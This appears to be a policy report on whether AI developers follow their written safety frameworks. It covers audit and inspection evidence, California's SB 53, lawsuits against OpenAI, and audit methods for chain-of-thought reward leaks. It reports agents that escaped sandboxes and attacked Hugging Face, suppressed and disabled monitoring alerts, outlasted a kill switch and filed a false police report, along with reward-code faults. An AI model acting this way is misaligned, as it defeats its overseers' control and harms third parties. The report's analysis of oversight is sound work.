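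4. Later in the experiment, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, though the true emissions were often above it. Auditors under the new arrangement reported much more truthfully, and the plants they visited then cut their pollution.

Both groups of plants had the same limits and the same duty to file an audit report, so the documentation requirement cannot explain the improvement. It came from changing who did the audits, who paid for them and whether anyone rechecked them. These changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also took place in one state, where the old system was badly corrupted, and the same reform would probably achieve less where auditors are already fairly honest.

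Letting firms pay their own auditors is a less obvious problem than bribery. Even without an improper payment or an instruction, knowing that the plant can hire someone else next year is enough to influence an auditor.

### What do inspections add?

California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared them with similar eligible workplaces that were not chosen. Injuries and the cost of compensating injured workers fell at the inspected workplaces, and the study found no sign that the firms lost jobs or sales.

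The two groups again had to obey the same rules, so the visit made the difference. Because of the lottery, inspectors are unlikely to have picked workplaces that were about to improve. The study does not show what a visit would do in an office or a laboratory, and inspectors of building sites and factories can see many hazards by walking around. Johnson, Levine and Toffel later studied a federal programme that also allocated some inspections at random, and again found fewer serious injuries.

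More inspections do not always reduce pollution, however. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which randomly chosen plants were inspected more often. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but average pollution did not fall significantly, so counting only inspections and citations would have made the programme look successful. The additional visits rarely led to costly penalties, and the regulator was already using its own judgment to target the worst polluters.

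In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined which firms keep their promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

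That combination could arise because firms that volunteer want to improve, and regular inspection gives their managers a reason to keep going when budgets are tight. A firm that signs up to escape a penalty has achieved its aim once it signs. The plants chose whether to make the commitment, so differences between their managers may also explain part of the result. If the result carries over to AI, outsiders should put more trust in a commitment that a developer made when nothing had gone wrong than in one it announced after an incident, though they should want to check both.

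### How well do these conditions hold for AI developers?

Inspection is the condition that AI developers meet least. Californian employers could not refuse a visit or choose which rooms the inspector saw. METR and Redwood Research have examined parts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work, but the companies decided what to show them. A single tour would also be of little use, since an inspector needs logs and tests to find a faulty reward function. Even regular inspection does not ensure that steps are followed. US federal agencies are audited every year, and many still miss steps that they have clearly described.

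AI developers also generally choose their outside evaluators, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. There is no evidence that evaluators of AI models have falsified results to please a developer, and METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Claude Opus 4. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to be tactful, even if the company doesn't pay it. Legislators could copy the Gujarat arrangement by having a public body assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and send a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult because it needs a large pool of competent auditors. Few organisations have the skills to examine a frontier training run, and some of them already work for the developers.

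Training would be easier to arrange, and would help with some steps more than others. Staff who respond to alerts could rehearse what to do when an agent leaves its sandbox, much as a surgical team practises its pause before the first cut. That might have helped OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, but it would have done little about the software faults that exposed chains of thought to Anthropic's reward code.

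The hardest condition for AI developers to meet is a measurable outcome. Surgeons can count deaths, and auditors can measure emissions from a chimney. Researchers in Ontario had hundreds of thousands of operations to compare, so they could discover that a popular policy had not achieved what people expected. AI developers release only a few major models a year, and the disasters that their safety steps are meant to prevent may occur once or never. A study designed like the Norwegian trial could not detect a change in something so rare.

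Developers can measure some things without waiting for a disaster, such as the share of training episodes in which reward code could read the model's reasoning, or the time between an alert and a shutdown. An independent auditor could check both against logs. These figures show whether staff and systems carried out a step, but linking the step to safety requires separate evidence. In the WHO study, the hospital whose patients improved most never completed all six measured steps for any patient. The researchers would have recorded it as a failure if they had not also counted infections and deaths.

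## Do laws that require written safety frameworks make AI developers follow them?

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nobody knows yet whether developers follow their frameworks more closely as a result. The law is less than a year old, no authority has publicly found a developer in breach of it, and it makes nobody responsible for checking what developers do. A watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and both disputes are largely about what OpenAI's own words mean.

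### What SB 53 requires

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models, and asked a group of experts to advise on a new policy. SB 53 draws on their report. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The main duties in SB 53 fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) has the full text.

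The law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

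A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. It must also describe how the developer makes sure that it carries out the rest. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it uses its own legal and compliance reviews to check whether staff follow the document.

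Developers have other documents to produce as well:

- With each new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report. This summarises the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.
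- It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could work under a looser rule for a month before outsiders saw it.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well the developer follows its framework, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This exception could matter when a technical error makes a statement false. Suppose a developer states that its reward functions never read a model's chain of thought, but a software fault causes them to do so. The developer could probably rely on the exception if staff had tested the reward functions, but would have a weaker case if nobody had checked.

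Before the law, a developer that broke its framework risked criticism and perhaps the loss of some customers. Now it also risks a fine. It may still weaken a promise, but it must disclose the change and give a reason. The law therefore covers both writing down safety steps and carrying them out. It is much weaker on verification, because it requires no audits or agency inspections, and a developer could probably satisfy the item on outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them.

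### Which incidents must developers report?

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that the definition of "critical safety incident" is narrower than the name suggests.

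| What counts as a critical safety incident | Would the Hugging Face attack count? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | Probably not, because the known damage was far below the law's thresholds |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
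| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The last of these excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so the exclusion may not apply. But OpenAI could argue that exploiting an unknown flaw in a sandbox is not deception, or that the attack did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

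OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This episode fits the definition better, but the developer is still the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The errors that let Anthropic's reward code read chains of thought would not qualify, because faulty software caused them, not a deceptive model.

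The public may never learn whether a company reported a particular incident. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027. The office must review developers' reports, but it has no duty to look for incidents that developers did not report.

### Who can report a breach, and who can punish it?

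Without inspectors, the state depends heavily on employees to reveal broken promises. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

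If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who files a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Sharing reports with directors could help in a case like the one at OpenAI, where employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its tests properly and the executives put the release schedule first. A report through this channel would also have reached the board.

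But the law defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training environments and discovers that a reward function takes the model's reasoning as input may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer in some circumstances, but it doesn't provide the special internal reporting channel.

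Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation of the framework rules. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large, so a developer under pressure to release a model might decide that a single fine costs less than a delay. Several violations would cost more, and a company may worry more about a lawsuit exposing its internal messages than about the penalty.

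### How the law may reward vague promises

Imagine that one developer promises two weeks of outside testing before every release, while another writes that it "may seek outside input where appropriate". Both then release a model after three days of outside testing. Only the first has broken the law, although both did the same thing. The first developer would therefore have good reason to adopt the second's wording the next year.

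OpenAI's framework also has a good deal of noncommittal wording. The company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and it may carry out lighter evaluations "from time to time". Its firmer commitments include evaluating covered models before deployment, recording why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and not deploying a model whose remaining risks are too high. But OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that it had broken the last of these commitments.

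It is easier to tell when a company has broken a precise promise. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Outsiders could challenge this only because the framework specified a test and a number. If xAI did the same today, it might face a fine, so developers now have a reason to leave such numbers out of their frameworks.

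SB 53 sets some limits on how vague a framework can be. A framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous models, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a document that does not meet the law's requirements. But no court has decided how specific a framework must be.

A company can also keep its more demanding promises in a document separate from the framework the law requires. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It still uses its older Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The older document contains the promise to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could therefore argue that breaking this promise would not violate SB 53. The argument has weaknesses,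 because the newer framework describes the two documents as together setting out the company's practices, and because the ban on misleading statements applies wherever a developer makes them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The company added safeguards against misuse by customers, such as a program that monitors conversations for hacking.

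The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework also required safeguards in case the model deceived OpenAI's staff, sabotaged research or hid its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that any internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

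Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning, but this would be easier to believe if the company had published that meaning before it had a model that the broader one would have affected.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust way to measure this and relied on substitute tests such as TerminalBench. A company spokesperson said that internal experts had confirmed the result. However, according to the same card, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis.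 This is some evidence of an ability that OpenAI thought was missing, though it does not prove that the model could have planned and carried out sabotage on its own.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It classed the model's hacking ability as High without definitive evidence, because it could not rule out that the ability was that strong. For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards, which it would have applied if it had been equally cautious about both.

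OpenAI already monitored its staff's use of Codex and considered the results reassuring. But this monitoring reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened, and OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it would not have been adequate for the formal report on safeguards against these internal risks. If the framework required the safeguards, then by its own account OpenAI had not fully met the requirement. Its sincere belief that it was complying might reduce the penalty, but SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework.

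California's Department of Justice told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not say whether it was investigating. No authority has publicly ruled on the accusation.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four categories of risk and sets out three tiers for each except harmful manipulation. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the new evidence is that the company had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

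Forlini describes the framework as committing OpenAI to assign each new model a tier in every category, but OpenAI writes in the framework that it estimates risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It does not explicitly promise to publish them.

That wording does not fully answer the accusation. OpenAI also says it publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment under its framework. So if OpenAI assessed a model's risk of escaping human control, it should have published a summary. Otherwise, it would have to explain why an assessment was not appropriate or practicable for some of its most powerful models.

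OpenAI again replied that it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework. This defence is stronger for some categories than for others.

| Risk category | OpenAI's description of its tiers | Is there a similar rating under the Preparedness Framework? |
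|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Measurable thresholds that it uses for decisions | Yes; Astra was rated Critical, which closely matches Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tiers based on how much the model helps, with biology the priority among its evaluations | Yes, for biological and chemical weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers set out; the approach is "exploratory", and monitoring after release may be more useful than testing before it | Not among the risks rated for GPT-5.3-Codex |
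| Loss of control | "Exploratory", except for AI self-improvement | Only partly, through the rating for self-improvement |

Readers could work out Astra's cyber tier from its Critical rating, so publishing the tier would have added little. They could not work out its loss-of-control tier because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. A rating for self-improvement covers part of the risk, but a model could deceive its monitors or evade shutdown without being able to improve itself. This is the strongest part of the complaint, though OpenAI has hedged its commitments on loss of control.

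Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that developers can choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through". If he is right about the tiers, the case resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, with one document for the regulator and another that guides the work. OpenAI may instead have assigned the tiers internally and left them out of its system cards, which would be a much smaller failure of practice but could still violate the duty to publish. Only someone with access to the company's records could tell which happened, and no authority has publicly ruled on this accusation either.

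### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's testing practices. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws rather than SB 53: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances, which harm a right or interest that a whole community shares.

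The state therefore brings no separate claim under SB 53. It could still argue, as part of the first claim, that OpenAI violated SB 53, since the law behind that claim covers unlawful practices in general.

According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the state bases its nuisance claim on the argument that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

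OpenAI's own account of the incident partly supports this. Its staff saw warnings in May, June and early July, and the tests continued. The state still has to prove that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, and OpenAI can point out that it had tested its sandbox and did not know about the flaws the agents used.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report or publish most of them unless they met its narrow definition. Still, an investigation with a subpoena produced about three times the public count, which suggests that a developer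 can leave a lot out of its voluntary disclosures.

The state says OpenAI obstructed the investigation by withholding details of the incidents and answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not answered its "detailed questions" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General, and would continue to do so. Even if other developers have the same problem, that would not show that OpenAI's assurances were accurate, though it might make the lawsuit seem unfair.

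Bonta's office has not publicly explained why it chose older laws over SB 53, but it was probably because SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks and its penalties are purely financial. Under the older laws, the state is asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and for any profits from the alleged misconduct. These orders matter much more than the fines it seeks, which are $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the fines would total $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

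OpenAI's framework would also have made an SB 53 case harder. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internally used models only "in some cases", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. The state could have relied on another passage, in which OpenAI writes that it triages, investigates and escalates possible safety incidents "as appropriate" under its internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The framework was already public when on-call staff advised against stopping the test on 27 June. But because of the words "as appropriate", the state would have had to prove that the decision was inappropriate as well as unwise.

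Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed their own case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order and cites several incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. These lawsuits may do more than SB 53 to make developers' internal records public. They also give companies another reason to promise less in public, because it is harder to accuse a company of misleading people about how it supervises its tests if it never claimed to supervise them constantly.

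### Does anyone have to check under other laws?

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Faster reports could help the state respond to an incident, but they do not show whether a developer follows its framework when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

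Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who only read policies and interviewed staff could still miss violations, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor also matters.

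In the European Union, developers can use a code of practice to show how they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the code. OpenAI commits to assessing the framework at least once a year, and to writing and carrying out a repair plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the code. This is a more explicit commitment to fix lapses than the document makes for SB 53, but OpenAI still assesses its own adherence.

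The European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Who checks whether the developer follows its framework? |
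|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody has to; the Attorney General may sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | No annual independent audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The developer checks itself under the code; the Commission may evaluate its models |

Evaluating a finished model can reveal dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, but it may not show whether staff followed the developer's procedures while training it. The Commission would need to examine the company's records to find that out. It may soon try to do so. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could penalise a developer for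 how it assessed a released model, but not for letting an experimental one break into another company during a test.

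## What makes a written safety step hold in practice?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, which nobody could allege if it had never written any. Testers also need a written rule to know whether the behavior they find is a fault. Suppose they discover that a reward function gives higher scores when a model's reasoning sounds honest. This is a fault at a developer that forbids rewards from depending on the chain of thought, but it could be intended at one that deliberately trains its models' reasoning.

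A document can also assign responsibility for a check. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's article about Anthropic's errors called this kind of fault a solved problem in software development, and guessed that nobody had written or enforced the tests because the infrastructure and safety teams had not talked to each other. Whether or not the guess is right, a rule naming one owner for all training environments would have made someone responsible for the tests.

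The owner may still forget, run out of time or trust software that doesn't work. Developers can guard against this by blocking work until a test passes, reading samples, collecting evidence automatically and letting outsiders check.

### A gate for the chain-of-thought rule

A gate is a check, built into the tools, that blocks work until someone completes a step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes and some classifiers as "blocking interventions", separately from monitoring that examines activity afterwards.

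A gate for the chain-of-thought rule could use the test that Redwood Research proposed, in which the tester edits only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes. Suppose a model adds up a list of expenses and answers 4,180 when the correct total is 4,810.

1. The tester takes a saved attempt and keeps the task *x* and the answer *y*, including any actions the model took.
2. The tester replaces the reasoning *z* with different text, *z′*.
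3. The scoring software used in training scores both versions.
4. The tester compares *R*(*x*, *z*, *y*) with *R*(*x*, *z′*, *y*). If the rule holds, the two are equal whatever *z′* contains.

The replacement text matters, because a reward function may read the reasoning but react only to certain things in it.

| New reasoning | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|
| "The total is 4,810" | Code that awards a point if the correct number appears anywhere in the text |
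| "I'll make up a total and hope nobody checks" | A grading model that takes off marks for bad intentions |
| A long and careful but irrelevant calculation | A grading model that rewards apparent effort |

Simple code gives the same input the same score every time, so one difference proves a leak. A grading model may give the same attempt 7 out of 10 on one run and 8 on the next, so the tester has to score each version many times and compare the averages.

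If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the tester runs each version *n* times, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*). With 50 runs of each version, the standard error is 0.2 points, so a shift of half a point would probably be detectable. A shift of 0.1 points would need about 800 runs of each version to reach two standard errors. The test can find large effects but is poor at ruling out small ones, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's comparison between graders.

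The tester can avoid this noise by putting a random string in the reasoning and searching for it in the exact text that the reward function receives. This detects exposure even if the score does not change. It could miss exposure if another model summarises the reasoning first, because the summary may leave out the string. A developer could use both checks.

Either check has to run on the real training software, and again whenever somebody changes that software. A separate test copy might remove the reasoning correctly while a misconfigured production system leaves it in. Rescoring one episode in a thousand with altered reasoning during training would add about 0.1% to the computation needed for scoring, and could catch a fault that an update introduced halfway through.

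A gate's false alarms can hold up a training run, and staff who see many of them may start to let flagged environments through, as Anthropic's reviewers did after some correct warnings. An environment missing from the developer's list may never reach the gate. Many safety steps, such as testing a model adequately for dangerous capabilities, have no clear pass-or-fail criterion for software to check.

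A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic revised its past assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that a "kill switch" at OpenAI failed to stop a rogue agent.

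Developers can look for such failures by testing the gate, for example by planting an environment built to show the reasoning to its reward function. If that environment passes the gate, earlier passes may be worthless too.

### How many samples are enough?

The invariance test finds only the kind of fault it was designed for. Someone who reads real training episodes may notice other problems if the sample contains them. If a share *p* of episodes is faulty, *n* independent random episodes are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

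| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (larger Anthropic error, in Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (one of OpenAI's affected graders) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% (Anthropic's new target) | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller error in Opus 4.6) | 1% | About 30,000 |

To have a 95% chance of catching a rare fault that affects a fraction *p* of episodes, an auditor needs to check about 3/*p* samples. After 100 clean samples, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the fault affects less than about 3% of episodes. In a training run of 10 million episodes, almost 300,000 could still be faulty.

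The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every faulty episode. A reviewer who hasn't been told to look for exposed reasoning may see a chain of thought in the grader's input and assume it belongs there. If the reviewer recognises only one faulty episode in ten, the chance of catching a fault that affects 8% of episodes in a sample of 100 drops from 99.98% to about 55%. Reading more samples won't help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule at all.

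Samples also have to be independent, which is difficult because software faults tend to cluster. The larger error in Mythos Preview, for example, was confined to three areas of training. Suppose 8% of a developer's environments are faulty, and an auditor saves time by reading 20 episodes from each of five randomly chosen environments. The auditor still reads 100 episodes, but has a 66% chance (0.92^5) of choosing only sound environments.

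The auditor can take advantage of clustering by sampling every type of environment. Suppose a developer has 500 types, and one that makes up only 0.01% of all episodes leaks the reasoning every time. A simple random sample would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of including that type. Reading one episode of each type would be certain to include it and would require only 500 episodes.

The smaller error in Opus 4.6 was also concentrated in requests for long reports related to misuse, and Anthropic has not published what share of those requests it affected. If a type leaks only occasionally, the auditor needs to read several episodes of that type.

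The timing of an audit also matters. Redwood Research suggests closer audits of the parts of training that have more influence on the model, such as the end, where the smaller error was concentrated. It also points out that a developer may not have a representative sample of its environments until it has trained a production model. An audit might then come too late for that model, but it could still protect the next one.

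At an optimistic two minutes per episode, a person could read 100 episodes in an afternoon, but 30,000 would take 1,000 hours. A developer could use a model to read them instead, but a person would still have to separate its correct warnings from its false ones. If 0.01% of episodes are faulty, a model that catches every faulty episode and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones would produce about three correct warnings and 300 false ones across 30,000 episodes.

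### Evidence that a computer can check

A computer can sometimes check every case, so nobody has to sample. For example, the National Archives could run a nightly search for enabled accounts unused for 60 days. With the results, its auditors would not need to rely on the written procedure or on a record of accounts that staff had disabled.

FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, is trying to do this on a larger scale. In its traditional process, a cloud company describes in writing how it meets each security requirement, often over hundreds of pages, and an assessor compares the description with the system. In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a new approach called 20x, in which companies supply machine-readable evidence for a set of "key security indicators" and automate as many of the checks as they can. FedRAMP first piloted 20x that year for services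 with low security requirements. By the end of 2025, it had started a second pilot for services with moderate requirements, and it planned wider use in 2026.

Automatic evidence goes out of date less easily than a written description, but someone still has to decide what to measure. If a search for idle accounts leaves out the accounts that software uses to log in, it can return zero while hundreds of them remain open. It also can't find accounts on a server missing from the inventory. An assessor therefore has to examine the search and the inventory as well as the result. The pilots provide evidence about whether companies can produce such data, but not about whether their services suffer fewer breaches.

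Software developers have a related way to prove how they made a program. The build service that turns source code into a finished program can record which version of the code it used and which steps it ran. It then signs the record with a cryptographic key so that anyone can detect later changes. The best-known specification for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its first build level requires that a record exist, and the second requires that a hosted service generate and sign it. The third requires protections that make the record hard for the people running the build to forge.

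By 2025, GitHub and the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages supported signed records. Publishers could still release packages without them, so a missing record was weak evidence that anything was wrong.

An AI developer could sign similar records for a training run, covering the version of each reward function, the list of environments and the result of each invariance test. An auditor could then check that the code used in training was the same code that passed the test. If an independent log also recorded the time of each signature, staff would find it much harder to run a test after release and backdate it.

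A signed record can still be false. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the infected update with its genuine key. Intruders who control a build service can likewise use it to sign a false record. Even an accurate signed record of a test would prove only that somebody had run the test, not that it was well designed. Developers would also have to store a great deal of old code and data.

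### METR's dispute with Anthropic

All these methods still let a developer judge its own work. In November 2026, METR published two documents after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines what Anthropic told the public about this in August.

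The two organisations disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its own policy, the point when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development by the time it reaches this threshold. When Anthropic takes these other safety steps therefore depends on when it accepts that it has reached the threshold.

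Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

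METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A figure of 1.97 is below 2, so the public wording was accurate if that indicator was right. But nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. METR's main estimate, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the scores fit a figure of about 1.4 if part of the rise was a one-off jump from a larger training run. A threshold like this needs a written rule for uncertain cases, because otherwise a company can pick the reading that requires less of it. For example, the rule could treat the threshold as crossed once the upper end of the plausible range reaches 2.

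Anthropic later announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build next and on its overall rate of progress. At the time, it had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

### What METR could see and publish

METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews.

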